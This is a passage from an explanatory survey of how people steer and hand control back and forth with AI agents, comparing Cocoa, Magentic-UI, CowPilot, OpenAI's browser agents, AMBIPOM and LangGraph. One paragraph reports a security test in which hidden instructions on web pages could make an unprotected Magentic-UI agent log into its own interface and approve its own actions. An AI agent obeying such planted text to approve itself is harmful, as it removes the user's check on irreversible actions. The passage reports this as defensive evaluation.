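Several participants wanted to see what information the agent was using. One could not tell whether the agent drew on their other plans when it wrote a new one. It did, but Cocoa did not show this in the document. Three others wanted to see the shared context, which is the information available to all the steps, and which parts of it each step used.

This is a serious gap in the shared representation, because users can correct only what they can see. Suppose Nora's document still contains an old note dismissing one method of collecting feedback. The agent might leave that method out of its plan, and the list of steps would not show why. If she noticed the method was missing, she could add it herself, but the outdated note would remain and might affect the next plan.

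A single step can also hide several requests. In the earlier version by Feng and colleagues, the model is instructed to turn each step into a list of requests for the agent, with one for each search query, keeping only the five to ten most relevant if there are more than ten. A user who approved 14 queries could therefore get results from ten or fewer, and might not be able to tell from the list of papers which queries the agent skipped.

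The other complaint was that when Cocoa writes new steps after an edit, they replace the old ones. Some participants wanted to keep the old steps because their outputs could still be useful. Feng and colleagues suggest letting users branch a plan, swap steps in and out, or set checkpoints from which to explore. They acknowledge that showing two versions of a plan side by side is awkward in a document, which runs from top to bottom.

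Participants already treated some outputs as fixed. One was satisfied with the papers from an early search and worked only on improving the next step. Cocoa allows this because editing a step does not change the steps above it. Replanning may change the steps below it, however. Nora would presumably want to keep a later step that she had written herself or already done, but the paper does not explain whether replanning treats such a step differently from one the agent wrote.

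A few participants would have preferred a less complete plan at the start. When brainstorming, they did not know what the next step should be until they had seen the result of the last one. For such tasks, Feng and colleagues suggest shorter, partial plans. Such plans would also have fewer steps that a later edit could make obsolete.

### Why steering did not bring better results

In the lab study, Cocoa differed from the chat in several ways. It showed a plan, let people edit both the plan and the outputs, and could run one step at a time. Any of these could have raised the ratings, so the study does not establish that an editable plan alone makes an agent easier to steer. It is also unclear from the interviews which feature mattered, since one participant praised both the ability to return to a particular step and the precision of editing its output.

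Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing versions of Cocoa with parts removed, such as one that cannot run steps one at a time. An experiment with four groups like those in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment would separate the effects of plan editing and output editing, and show whether people need an editable plan if they can correct a list of papers.

The lack of a gain in utility is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues note that usefulness depends on many things outside the system, such as how much a participant had already thought about the question. Cocoa also received fewer very low ratings for utility, and they suggest that steering may have helped people avoid the worst outputs. With 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

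People's changes may also not have improved the agent's results. In the Plan-Then-Execute experiment, participants edited correct plans and made them worse. Cocoa's participants were experts on their own projects, so their changes were probably better informed, but there is no way to confirm this from the study because each task was a real open question with no correct answer to compare with the results. A blind comparison of the final summaries by other experts would have helped, as would a few irrelevant papers planted in the search results.

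The ratings may be slightly too favorable to Cocoa, because the first author ran every lab session and participants could probably guess which of the two systems was new. The chat system also resembled the research tools of 2024, which mostly answered questions in a conversation. The result is therefore little evidence of how Cocoa would compare with a current agent that shows a plan and accepts corrections as it works.

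### Whether the agent can hand over a step

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) write that Cocoa, unlike their web agent, has no dynamic handoffs from the agent to the user and no dynamic replanning outside the planning phase. The published description of Cocoa contradicts part of this.

Cocoa replans during a run when the user makes a change. Nora changes a later step after seeing the results of an earlier one, and participants in the lab did the same. Feng and colleagues do not describe the agent rewriting the remaining steps on its own after a disappointing result, so the criticism applies only to replanning that the agent starts itself.

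The point about handoffs is stronger, because Cocoa's agent can hand a step to the user during the run only when it fails to complete that step. Otherwise it stops only where the plan assigns a step to the user or where the user has asked for a pause. Magentic-UI's agent can also stop to ask a question when it meets an unexpected ambiguity. In Cocoa, a search that returned 40 plausible but irrelevant papers would probably count as a success, so in a continuous run the agent would go on to summarise them unless Nora happened to look at the list first.

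## Magentic-UI and the handover of a web browser

Cocoa arranges most handovers in the plan, but users of Microsoft's Magentic-UI can also take over the agent's web browser at any moment. Starting a takeover is easy because people already know how to click on a web page. Giving the browser back is harder because the agent has to find out what the user did.

### A team with a human member

Magentic-UI is a team of agents led by the Orchestrator, which writes the plan, assigns the steps and tracks progress. WebSurfer operates the browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer finds and converts files. The user is also a team member, called UserProxy.

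In Mozannar and colleagues' design, each step of the plan consists of an agent's name, a title and details. If a user wants a spreadsheet of recent papers on computer-use agents, WebSurfer finds the papers in the first step and Coder puts them in a file in the second. The details specify which keywords WebSurfer should search for and which columns Coder should include. The user can reword, add, delete and reorder steps, or send comments and get a revised plan. Execution starts only when the user accepts the plan by pressing a button or typing a reply.

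The Orchestrator then works in a loop, starting each round with a progress ledger, a short assessment of the current step. If the ledger shows that the plan no longer works, the Orchestrator writes a new plan and asks the user to approve it. Otherwise, it moves on to the next step if the current one is complete, then sends an instruction to the agent responsible. After the last step, it writes the final answer.

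The plans are coarse, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks Mozannar and colleagues ran. WebSurfer may need many clicks to complete a single step, and it can change its approach within the step without going back to the Orchestrator. The plan a user accepts therefore leaves out much of what they might want to correct in the browser.

The Orchestrator chooses who does each step by reading a short description of each team member. According to the description of UserProxy, the user has access to the same browser as WebSurfer but cannot write or run code. The user can clarify the task, help when the team is stuck and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep automated visitors out. Under the same description, the Orchestrator must do its best with the other agents before asking the user.

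Mozannar and colleagues settled on this wording through informal testing because they had no data on when to interrupt someone. The instruction keeps interruptions rare but, as in Cocoa, most requests for help depend on the agents recognising a failure.

### Asking before irreversible actions

Magentic-UI handles action approval separately, through a component named ActionGuard. The developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. File uploads are labelled always irreversible, so the system asks the user first, but it scrolls without asking because scrolling can be undone. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. It is instructed to require approval before the agent submits a form, sends an email, buys something or types sensitive information, and whenever it is unsure.

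This concentrates approval requests on the mistakes that do the most harm. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's browser agent Operator made consequential mistakes in 13 of the 100 sample tasks OpenAI tested it on. It emailed the wrong person in one case and set a medication reminder for the wrong date in another. A request for approval could have stopped the email if the user had checked the address.

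The labels describe types of action, but how much harm an action can do depends on the website. The same kind of click can add a pizza to a basket or pay for it. In a study of 12 people using Magentic-UI, half thought they didn't need to approve adding items to a cart, though two preferred more approval requests than strictly necessary. Four wanted a third answer besides yes and no. With only those two, someone who wants to change only the seat in a booking has to reject the booking and then explain the change separately.

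Approval also works only if the agent cannot press the approve button itself. Mozannar and colleagues tested 24 attacks, including web pages with hidden instructions for the agent, and none succeeded against the default configuration. That configuration runs its agents in isolated containers and gives them a browser without the user's saved logins. When the researchers turned the protections off in an experimental version, hidden instructions could make the agent log into its own interface and approve its own actions.

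### Changing a seat on the shuttle

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the system with an employee booking a shuttle to work for the next day. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot in the plan, accepts it, and later interrupts the agent to choose a different seat. The takeover might go as follows, with seat numbers added.

WebSurfer has selected seat 14, but the employee wants seat 3. They click on the agent's browser and immediately get control of it. They see a notice that they are in control and should let the agent know about any changes.

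When the employee pauses the agent, one of its actions may still be in progress. Mozannar and colleagues describe pausing as asynchronous but do not explain what happens to a click that has already been sent. If WebSurfer had just pressed "Continue", the booking site might now be holding seat 14. The employee has to check the page to find out, or they may end up with two seats.

The employee selects seat 3. The booking site now has the new seat, but the agent's history still has the old one. The employee types a message about the change, and sending it resumes the run. The Orchestrator writes a new ledger and checks whether the plan still works. The plan still works if only the seat has changed. If the employee has also switched to a later shuttle, a planned step that adds the departure to a calendar would be out of date, and the Orchestrator would have to replan and ask for approval again.

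WebSurfer continues from the page as the employee left it. At the payment page, it alerts the employee to come back and enter their card details, and ActionGuard prompts them to approve the booking.

If the employee had only typed "continue", WebSurfer would have had seat 14 in its history and seat 3 on the screen. It might have treated the difference as a mistake and switched back to seat 14. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a design tool whose agent could not tell users' edits from its own and sometimes reverted them.

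The shuttle example suggests what each side needs to know when control changes hands.

| | Handover, from agent to human | Handback, from human to agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes so far | The agent selected seat 14 but has not booked it | The human replaced seat 14 with seat 3 |
| Unfinished business | A click may still be in flight, and the site holds the seat for ten minutes | The human has not yet paid or confirmed |
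| Reason | The agent stopped at a CAPTCHA, or the human interrupted it | The human changed the seat on purpose and wants to keep it |
| Next step | The agent was about to open the payment page | The agent should continue to payment, where the human will enter the card |

Magentic-UI's live browser view shows the human much of the first column. The second column depends heavily on the message the human writes, because WebSurfer can see the current page in a screenshot, but the page may not show what was there before or why it changed. One sentence is enough to cover a single seat, but after ten minutes of comparing shuttles in several tabs, the employee would probably leave something out.

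### Simulated users on GAIA

Mozannar and colleagues measured the value of human help on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web searches, files and code. One question requires calculating the check digit that a botanical database's ID for an order of fungi would have if the ID were an ISBN. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

A second language model played the user. It had no tools, but it could comment on the plan, answer when the agent asked for help, and supply the final answer if the agent failed to produce one. In one condition the simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model than the GPT-4o used by the agents. In the other it ran on GPT-4o too, but had notes on each question that included a human-written plan for solving it.

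The agents alone answered 30.3 percent of the questions correctly. With the stronger model as the user, they reached 42.6 percent, and with the informed user 51.9 percent. They asked the stronger model for help in 4.3 percent of tasks, an average of 1.7 times in each of those tasks. They asked the informed user in 10 percent of tasks, an average of 1.1 times in each. Mozannar and colleagues see this as a sign that light human feedback can improve accuracy with a fraction of the effort of doing the work by hand.

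However, the agents' requests for help cannot explain most of the gain. With the informed user, the number of correct answers rose by about 35, but the agents asked for help in only about 16 tasks. Apart from chance differences between runs, at least half of the improvement must have come from the simulated user's comments on the plan or from its final answers. The informed user gave the final answer in 18 percent of tasks, or about 29, and its notes often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues tuned its instructions so that it would only guide the agents, and it gave the answer away in 6 percent of the tasks that the agents finished themselves. This figure excludes the tasks that the simulated user answered for them.

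"Magentic-UI: Towards Human-in-the-loop Agentic Systems" calls its results with a simulated user a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in whenever they like. But real people can also do harm by stepping in, as participants in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment did when they edited correct plans. A simulated user also answers immediately, never misses a notification and never has to catch up on what the agent has done. The simulated user had no tools, so it could give advice but could not take over the browser. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether an agent can continue sensibly after someone else has used its browser.

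### Three tasks at once

In the study with real people, 12 participants each spent an hour with Magentic-UI and ran three tasks at the same time. The tasks were to order a Hawaiian pizza, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. The study did not measure how often the results were correct.

Some participants took over to get past delays and fix errors. For example, the agent chose Monday prices for someone who had asked for a weekend, and searched for hotels on a blog instead of a travel site. Others took over to make a decision themselves or look into something related.

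Ten participants changed part of the plan during the run, but the agent did not always follow their changes. One complained that "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there, as Cocoa's users can. Two got stuck at CAPTCHAs that rejected them even after they had taken over, so designers cannot assume that human takeover will resolve every obstacle.

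Several participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was underspecified, such as what their budget was for a restaurant. This preference conflicts with the instruction to ask the user last. Two preferred to answer several questions in one interruption, which would suit people running other tasks.

Running tasks in the background also made handovers harder. Some participants found it easy to return to a task with the help of the summaries, but others struggled. One said it was hard to know what the agent had done unless they checked immediately. Participants gave the system a fairly good usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but only 41.7 percent said they would like to use it frequently. All of them were new to the system, so practice might have reduced some of these problems.

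### Recording what the human does

CowPilot, a browser extension, makes handback easier by recording the user's actions during a takeover. The agent highlights the button or field it wants to use and displays its reasoning for up to five seconds (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025). If the user does nothing, the action goes ahead. The user can instead reject or pause it and work on the page directly.

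From then on, the extension records clicks, typing, scrolling and page changes. Raw browser events include irrelevant ones, such as the mouse passing over a menu, so a language model removes these and rewrites the rest in the same form as the agent's own actions. When the user presses "resume", the agent reads these actions as part of its history before choosing its next step. In one example, the agent cannot find a forum about space, so the user opens it and hands back control. The agent then finds the requested post and goes to its comments.

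With this design, the shuttle agent would learn that the employee had replaced seat 14 with seat 3 even if the employee forgot to mention it, but it would not learn why. A history of clicks also contains false starts. If the employee opened the page for a later shuttle, read it and went back, the agent has to infer that they rejected that option.

Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on simulated websites. Three of them acted as the users. The agent completed 48 percent of the tasks alone, people completed 89 percent alone, and the two together completed 95 percent. When they worked together, the human intervened 0.73 times per task on average and took 15.2 percent of the steps. The agent took the final step in 52 percent of tasks.

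With a much weaker model, the agent completed 4 percent of the tasks alone and 81 percent with a human. People working without the agent completed more tasks than that but took more than twice as many steps. The lead of 95 percent over 89 is one or two tasks out of 27, and the three users had built the system. The results show that control can pass back and forth within a task, but they are weak evidence that ordinary users would do better with the agent than alone. The study also did not test hiding the human's actions from the agent, so it is unclear how much the recording contributed.

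Silence during the five-second window counts as consent, which is reasonable for a search but dangerous for a payment if the user has looked away.

### Logins that the agent should not see

Recording everything the human does is a problem when the human types a password. CowPilot's recorder captures text entered in a field, so it would pass passwords to the language model unless the developers exclude password fields.

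OpenAI took the opposite approach with Operator. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent would ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. It normally saw the browser through screenshots, but in takeover mode it did not collect or screenshot what the user entered. On email and financial sites, a watch mode also required the user to supervise closely.

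In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, a mode of its chatbot that could also do research and work with files. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, the system captured no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. Afterwards, the agent would try "to continue from the prior workflow state". If that failed, it might have to re-establish the run or prompt the user again.

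This protects the password, but it also keeps the agent from seeing what else the human did. If the employee takes over to log in to the shuttle site, they might notice an old pick-up address in their profile and correct it. The agent then returns to a page that shows the account but not the address. It only has information from before the takeover, so it might book from the old address or report the wrong one in its summary. A system that hides more of a takeover has to rely more on the human to report what happened.

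Hiding the takeover from the agent protects what the user types, but it does not keep the account private. The user is still logged in when the agent resumes, so the agent has access to the account, and its new screenshots may show account details, past orders or a bank balance.

OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, which has its own cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser worked only on public pages at launch. If a site required a login or a payment, the task stopped, which avoided the privacy problem by excluding the tasks where it arises.

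By August 2026, OpenAI had added a secure sign-in form. Notebookcheck quotes the company as saying that credentials go directly from the form to the remote browser and that the model does not see them. The login persists for future tasks until it expires. Notebookcheck objects that the browser keeps the session cookie, which is enough to enter the account without the password or a second factor.

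For logins, the form works better than hiding the whole takeover from the agent. The human enters only the secret in the form, and the agent can continue on the signed-in page without receiving it. The form does not help when someone takes over to change a seat, because the agent then needs the details that a private takeover would hide.

A browser agent could offer both ordinary and private takeovers. In an ordinary takeover, it would record the user's actions, as CowPilot does. In a private one, it would record only that the user had completed a login or payment, and the user could add anything else the agent needed when handing back control. Alternatively, the agent could automatically mask passwords and card numbers and keep the rest. This is riskier because a message or a medical form can be private without containing a password field. But choosing between the two kinds of takeover takes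 effort from users, and some will choose wrongly.

Shared control of a browser depends on the takeover working. In a hands-on test by MacStories, *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the agent sometimes stopped and asked the reviewer to take over, but the interface had frozen, so neither could continue the task. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a simpler arrangement, in which the user and ChatGPT see the same page and ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in.

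### When people step in, and why

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) used CowPilot to collect a larger set of takeovers, called CowCorpus. Twenty people each completed ten standard tasks with the agent, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten tasks of their own choice.

People took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a standard task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they had chosen. They were in control for about 24 of 117 seconds in standard tasks and 14 of 86 seconds in chosen ones. The paper also reports 1,476 human steps in total, almost four per task, which does not fit these averages. Participants could try each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the corpus may contain fewer messy runs than ordinary use would produce.

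Participants intervened to correct errors, such as when the agent chose a location filter before finishing a product search, or to break a loop of repeated actions. They also stepped in when the agent departed from their preferences. Some specified a brand of toothpaste only after they saw the agent choosing one. Others helped with dropdown menus and CAPTCHAs, or took control early because a previous attempt had gone wrong and they did not want to risk an unrecoverable mistake.

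These reasons call for different responses when the user hands back control, even though the recorded clicks might look similar. A user who solves a CAPTCHA usually wants the agent to carry on as before. A user who chooses a brand has revealed a preference that may apply to the rest of the shopping list. A user who breaks a loop would want the agent to avoid the action that caused it.

Huq and colleagues also measured the handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one more action. They sorted the participants into four groups based on this rate and on how often participants intervened, how many steps they took and how late they stepped in.

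| Group | How often they intervened | When | Whether they gave control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Usually late | Seldom; they tended to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and for more steps | Fairly late | Often, alternating with the agent |
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Consistently, after brief interventions |

The grouping suggests that one handback procedure will not suit everyone. A collaborative user needs the agent to pick up a small correction quickly, while a takeover user may only need it not to interfere. But four groups are a lot for 20 people, most of whom used AI regularly, and the researchers set the number of groups in advance. A low handback rate can also result from late errors as well as from a preference for finishing alone. If the agent goes wrong on the last click and the user fixes it,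 the task is over, so the intervention counts as control that the user kept.

### Predicting when to ask

Huq and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each action, whether the user would intervene, based on the history, the current page and the agent's proposed action. The best trained model was right on 85.3 percent of steps. A program that always predicted "no intervention" would have scored exactly the same, because people intervened on only about one step in seven. The main reported result is that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, but the untrained versions were right on only 24 and 18 percent of steps.

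The model's results on interventions are more informative. The test set contained 251 steps, about 37 of which were interventions. The model correctly predicted eight of them and raised eight false alarms. On a separate measure that rewards good timing, it scored 0.303, barely above the 0.293 scored by Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model not trained on the corpus. These are small numbers from 2025 models, so a newer model with more data might do considerably better.

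The researchers built such predictions into a new version of the extension, PlowPilot, which prompts users only when they seem likely to intervene. Sixteen people used it, including four from the original group, and their ratings averaged 36.8 percent higher than the earlier ratings of CowPilot. Agreement that the agent saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The comparison is weak because 12 of the 16 had never used CowPilot and the two sets of ratings came from different rounds of the study. People may also have liked the new version just because it interrupted them less, whether or not it chose the right moments.

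Such a predictor could reduce unnecessary requests, but it would be a poor replacement for letting the user step in unasked. If the agent had invited the user in only when the best trained model predicted an intervention, it would have missed about 29 of the 37 moments when people in the test set took control.

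## AMBIPOM and the plan as an editable graph

Magentic-UI and Cocoa both store their plans as lists. A list gives the order of the steps but doesn't show whether a step needs the result of the one above it. After a step changes, the system must either rerun every step below it, as Cocoa does, or guess which results it can keep. AMBIPOM, a research prototype from May 2026, stores the plan as a graph whose connections show which results each step uses, which makes it possible to find the steps that a change affects. Users can edit the graph before and during the run. In a study with 13 people, the prototype's more advanced editing tools did not lead to better answers.

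### Steps joined by their results

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a tool for directing a team of agents. A planner running on GPT-4o breaks a question into steps and assigns each one to an agent for code, mathematics, web search or everyday reasoning. One question in the study asks for the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players, one of whom won an award in 1995 and the other in 2023. A plan could have a branch for each player, with one search for the name and another for the birthplace, and a final step that calculates the distance. If the first search returns the wrong winner for 1995, the 2023 branch is still valid. In a list, some of the 2023 steps would come after the faulty search and look doubtful too.

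Each step appears as a card showing its task, agent, status, and named inputs and outputs. A connection links an output of one step to an input of another, and connections cannot form a loop. After a step has run, its card also shows how the agent got the result, such as its search queries or code. Users can run one step or the whole plan, and can undo their edits. A chat panel beside the graph logs these edits and summarises what the planner changes.

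The planner's instructions require every step to be self-contained. An agent must be able to do its step using only that step's instruction and the outputs of the steps it depends on, and the instruction may not mention other steps or the original question. This makes the connections more trustworthy, because an agent that receives nothing else from the plan can depend only on steps connected to its own. In Cocoa, a step may also depend on a note elsewhere in the document.

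AMBIPOM therefore has the information needed to find stale steps, but He, Kim and colleagues do not say that it marks them. A user who changes one step has to work out which others to run again. Users can assign steps only to the four agents, not to themselves, but they can type a value into a step's input.

### Three ways in which edits differ

He, Kim and colleagues classify edits along three axes. *Mode* is whether the user edits the graph directly or describes the change in words. *Scope* is whether the change applies to the whole plan or a part the user has selected. *Level* is whether the change is a single edit, such as deleting a step or redrawing a connection, or a larger operation, such as merging several steps, splitting one in two or replanning.

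When the user edits the graph directly, the software applies the edit exactly as given. When the user writes feedback, the planner rewrites the plan. If *P* is the current plan, *S* the selected part and *F* the feedback, the new plan *P′* is

*P′* = planner(*P*, *F*) for the whole plan, and

*P′* = planner(*S*, *F*) ⊕ (*P* \ *S*) for a selected part.

The symbol ⊕ means fitting the rewritten part back into the rest of the plan, which stays unchanged. To fit, the new part must accept the same inputs and produce the same outputs as the old one. AMBIPOM shows the planner only the selected part and these inputs and outputs, because extra context made the planner more likely to break the required format.

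Users can merge or split steps by hand, or leave the details to the planner. To split a step automatically, they select it and press a button, and the planner generates the new steps from the task description.

### Thirteen people repairing faulty plans

The 13 participants came from one industrial research lab and used language models daily or constantly. Each answered four questions with AMBIPOM and four with a basic version that had the same graph but allowed only single edits and feedback on the whole plan. They started from plans that could contain errors, which they had to repair before submitting an answer.

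| Average result | Basic version | AMBIPOM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Essential steps in the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per question | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of direct editing, from 1 to 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The gap in correct answers is only four out of 52, so it is poor evidence that the advanced tools did harm. He, Kim and colleagues had expected the tools to lead to better plans, but found no sign of this. With the advanced tools, participants made about 50% more edits, and their plans were of much the same quality.

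The study cannot show whether a graph is better than a list, because both versions had the graph. Participants rated editing the graph manually as the least easy way to change a plan, since it involved choosing variables, connecting steps and arranging the cards. None preferred this method, though they still used it for small repairs. One participant asked for loops, because AMBIPOM cannot repeat a step for each item in a list.

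Feedback on the whole plan took the least effort to write, but one participant compared it to "rolling a dice" and avoided it for fear of breaking a plan that mostly worked. Participants often described a broad change in words and then fixed the details by hand. Of their 178 messages, 169 told the planner exactly what to do, such as splitting a step or using a certain output. The other nine described a problem and left the planner to find a solution.

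People also checked less as the sessions went on. Early on, many recalculated numbers or inspected intermediate results, but later they tended to accept anything that looked plausible. Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, so some of this was probably tiredness. Tiredness would also affect anyone who relied on a graph to oversee a long task.

### When a model rewrites the graph

He, Kim and colleagues also tested how well the planner follows feedback. They damaged 200 correct plans in known ways, such as by removing a step or giving one to the wrong agent, which produced 1,150 faulty plans. They then gave the planner an instruction describing the repair.

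When it rewrote only the selected part, all the other steps stayed the same by design, and when it rewrote the whole plan, 97 to 100 percent of them still did, depending on the type of repair. The fear that a rewrite will damage the rest of the plan therefore seems somewhat exaggerated, at least when the instruction names the exact steps to change. But even a rare unwanted change is a burden, because the user has to look through the whole plan to find it.

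Rewriting the whole plan also gave more correct answers. The researchers ran the repaired plans only for the mathematics problems, where 84 percent of answers were correct after a full rewrite and 54.5 percent after a rewrite of the selected part. The two methods did about equally well at rewording a step, but the full rewrite succeeded in restoring a missing step 86 percent of the time, compared with 12.8 percent for the partial rewrite. A planner given only part of the graph probably cannot infer what the missing step should supply to the rest.

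In a separate test, models wrote plans from scratch. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans out of 200, and another 16 that the software could not read. GPT-5-mini produced five faulty plans and no unreadable ones. Most of the faults were in the connections between steps and in mismatched inputs and outputs, while the overall logic was usually sound. Graphs therefore allow kinds of mistakes that lists don't, although newer models make them less often.

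### Forty papers and one correction

The connections are useful when a user corrects something halfway through a task. In a hypothetical example, an agent is making a table of published results that lists a contact for each paper.

1. Find 40 papers on the topic.
2. Keep the 12 most relevant.
3. Extract the main result from each of the 12.
4. Find contact details for the authors of all 40.
5. Build a table from the results and the contact details.

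After the agent finishes, the user removes two papers from the shortlist and adds one that the agent had left among the other 28. The shortlist now has 11 papers, and the agent has already read 10 of them.

Step 2 must not run again in any version of the system, because its output is now the user's own selection. Without attribution, the system might replace that selection. How the system handles the later steps depends on how much detail it has recorded.

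| What the system records | Extractions (step 3) | Author contacts (step 4) | Table (step 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of the steps | Repeats all 11 | Repeats all 40 papers | Rebuilds |
| Which steps use which results | Repeats all 11 | Keeps | Rebuilds |
| A separate result for each paper | Does 1 | Keeps | Rebuilds |

With a list, the system reruns steps 3, 4 and 5 because they come after the change. With a graph, it follows the connections from step 2 and reruns only steps 3 and 5, since step 4 gets its papers from step 1. But the shortlist is a single item in the graph, so when it changes, the agent extracts all 11 results again.

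To avoid this, the system has to store each extraction with the paper it came from. It can then compare the old and new shortlists, keep ten results, leave two out of the table and run one new extraction. In AMBIPOM, this would take a separate step for each paper. One participant asked for loops because of this kind of repetition.

Ten unnecessary extractions might take only a few minutes. The larger risk is that a language model can give a different answer the second time, so a rerun might change a figure the user had verified or overwrite one they had corrected by hand. The user would then have to check all 11 results instead of one.

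Separate records help only when the items are independent of each other. If step 3 ranked the papers against each other, removing two could change the position of the rest. Changing the instruction for step 3, for example to extract the sample size as well, would make every extraction stale. The system therefore also has to store the instruction that produced each result, so that it can detect when the instruction has changed.

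The rerun can sometimes stop early. If the agent rereads a corrected version of a paper and extracts the same result as before, the table is still valid. A step can also become outdated without any edit, for example because an author has changed jobs since step 4. The connections in the plan would not show this, so results from the outside world also need a date.

### When step 4 has sent emails

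Suppose step 4 had emailed each of the 40 papers' authors to ask for their data. If the plan were a list, correcting the shortlist would make the agent send all 40 emails again. The graph prevents this only because the user changed step 2. If the user had added a forty-first paper at step 1, step 4 would be stale, and rerunning it would send 41 emails, 40 of them duplicates.

A record for each paper would limit the rerun to the one new email. When the user removes a paper, the system can safely discard its extracted result, but if it also discards the email record, it loses its only evidence that the email was sent. If the user put the paper back a day later, the agent would email the same authors again.

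Returning to a checkpoint saved before step 4 would lose the evidence of all 40 emails. The task state therefore needs a separate record of outside effects that survives when the user deletes outputs, changes the plan or goes back to an earlier version. For each email, this record would hold the recipient, content, time and paper concerned. The agent would check the record before sending anything, instead of checking whether step 4 is complete.

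It may also be unclear whether an email was sent, for example if the connection fails just after the agent presses send. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two responses to this uncertainty. Retrying blindly can create a duplicate, while reconciling means treating the result as unknown until the service provides evidence. For the emails, the agent would check the sent folder before trying again. The record therefore needs an entry for "attempted, result unknown" as well as for "sent" and "not sent".

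Software engineers make a similar distinction. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises developers to let a step run at least once if repeating it is harmless, and at most once if it charges a card or sends a text message. If a step set to run at most once fails, its message may never go out. For requests to researchers, the user would probably accept that risk and send the missing ones later, but a safety warning might be worth sending twice.

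Agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, mostly leave this problem to the developer. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major frameworks and found none that guaranteed a tool call would take effect exactly once.

### Editing saved state in LangGraph

LangGraph, one of these frameworks, comes from the company LangChain. Developers write an agent as a graph of nodes, and the framework saves the agent's state as it runs. According to LangChain, a node can pause and wait indefinitely for a person, who can edit part of the state before the agent continues.

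When the agent resumes, however, LangGraph restarts the whole node, so anything the node did before the pause happens again. A node that emailed an author and then asked the user a question would send a second email after the user answered. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node, and to make them safe to repeat. It also recommends that the agent recheck facts that may have changed during a long wait, such as prices and stock levels.

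A developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint and change it. LangChain's *use time travel* explains that this creates a new branch and leaves the original history intact, so the user can compare the two. This would suit the participants in the Cocoa study who wanted to keep old steps after a change. The agent does not repeat the nodes before the checkpoint but runs all those after it, including any requests to outside services.

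If an agent built this way had run the five steps in sequence, correcting the shortlist would mean repeating steps 3, 4 and 5, as it would with a list. LangGraph's connections determine which node runs next, which is different from recording which results a node used.

LangChain's *Durable execution* describes a partial remedy. A developer can wrap each operation in a "task", and when an interrupted run resumes, the framework reuses the saved results of finished tasks. In one example, a single node fetches several web pages, each as its own task, which is close to keeping a record for each paper. But the saved results are only for resuming that run. Returning to an earlier checkpoint repeats outside requests, so the developer still needs a separate record of the emails.

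All of this is available to developers, but the person using the finished agent can edit only what the developer chose to put on the screen.

### Plans in files, and goals as part of the plan

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes a research agent, demonstrated at the EMNLP conference in 2025, that keeps its state in ordinary files in a workspace shared with the user. The agent writes its plan to a to-do file and saves its code and data beside it. The user can pause the agent, edit any of these files or run commands, and then let it continue. When the user changes a file, the system notifies the part of the agent that carries out the steps. A viewer shows successive changes to each file, and the user can go back to an earlier version.

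This gives people more freedom than AMBIPOM does, with less to learn. In the example, the user would open the shortlist file, delete two lines and add one. But Yang and Weng do not describe any record of which files depend on which, so the agent would have to work out that the extracted results no longer match the shortlist.

The ResearStudio paper states that every action in the system is reversible. That is plausible for files in a closed workspace, but it would not be true of sending an email. ResearStudio leaves browser control off by default, which limits what it can do outside that workspace.

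Yang and Weng tested the system only without human involvement, on the GAIA benchmark. They report an average score of 70.91 percent in the text but 69.70 percent in the table. Either score suggests that an agent can perform well in a workspace that people can edit, but the test doesn't show that the editing helps. Yang and Weng acknowledge this limitation and note that watching the agent continuously can be demanding.

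*Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* (Wang and Lu, Microsoft Research Asia) proposes a framework that extends what counts as editable. It argues that human and agent should share a lasting description of the work, and that either could edit any of its five parts: the goals and assumptions, the workflow with its dependencies, the available operations, the working materials, and reflection on what should change.

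The main addition is the goal, which would be an object in the graph with a connection to each step that relies on it. Suppose the user decides halfway through that only randomised trials should count. Nobody has edited step 2, but its shortlist is now stale because the agent chose the papers under a different standard. AMBIPOM has no connection that would show this, since its steps may not refer to the original question, so the user would have to notice the problem and ask for a new plan. With the goal in the graph, the system could find the affected steps in the same way as after any other edit.

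Wang and Lu present a conceptual model and do not test a system, so it is unclear whether an agent could keep all five parts consistent, or whether people would bother to update a formal statement of their goals.

### Whether anyone will maintain the graph

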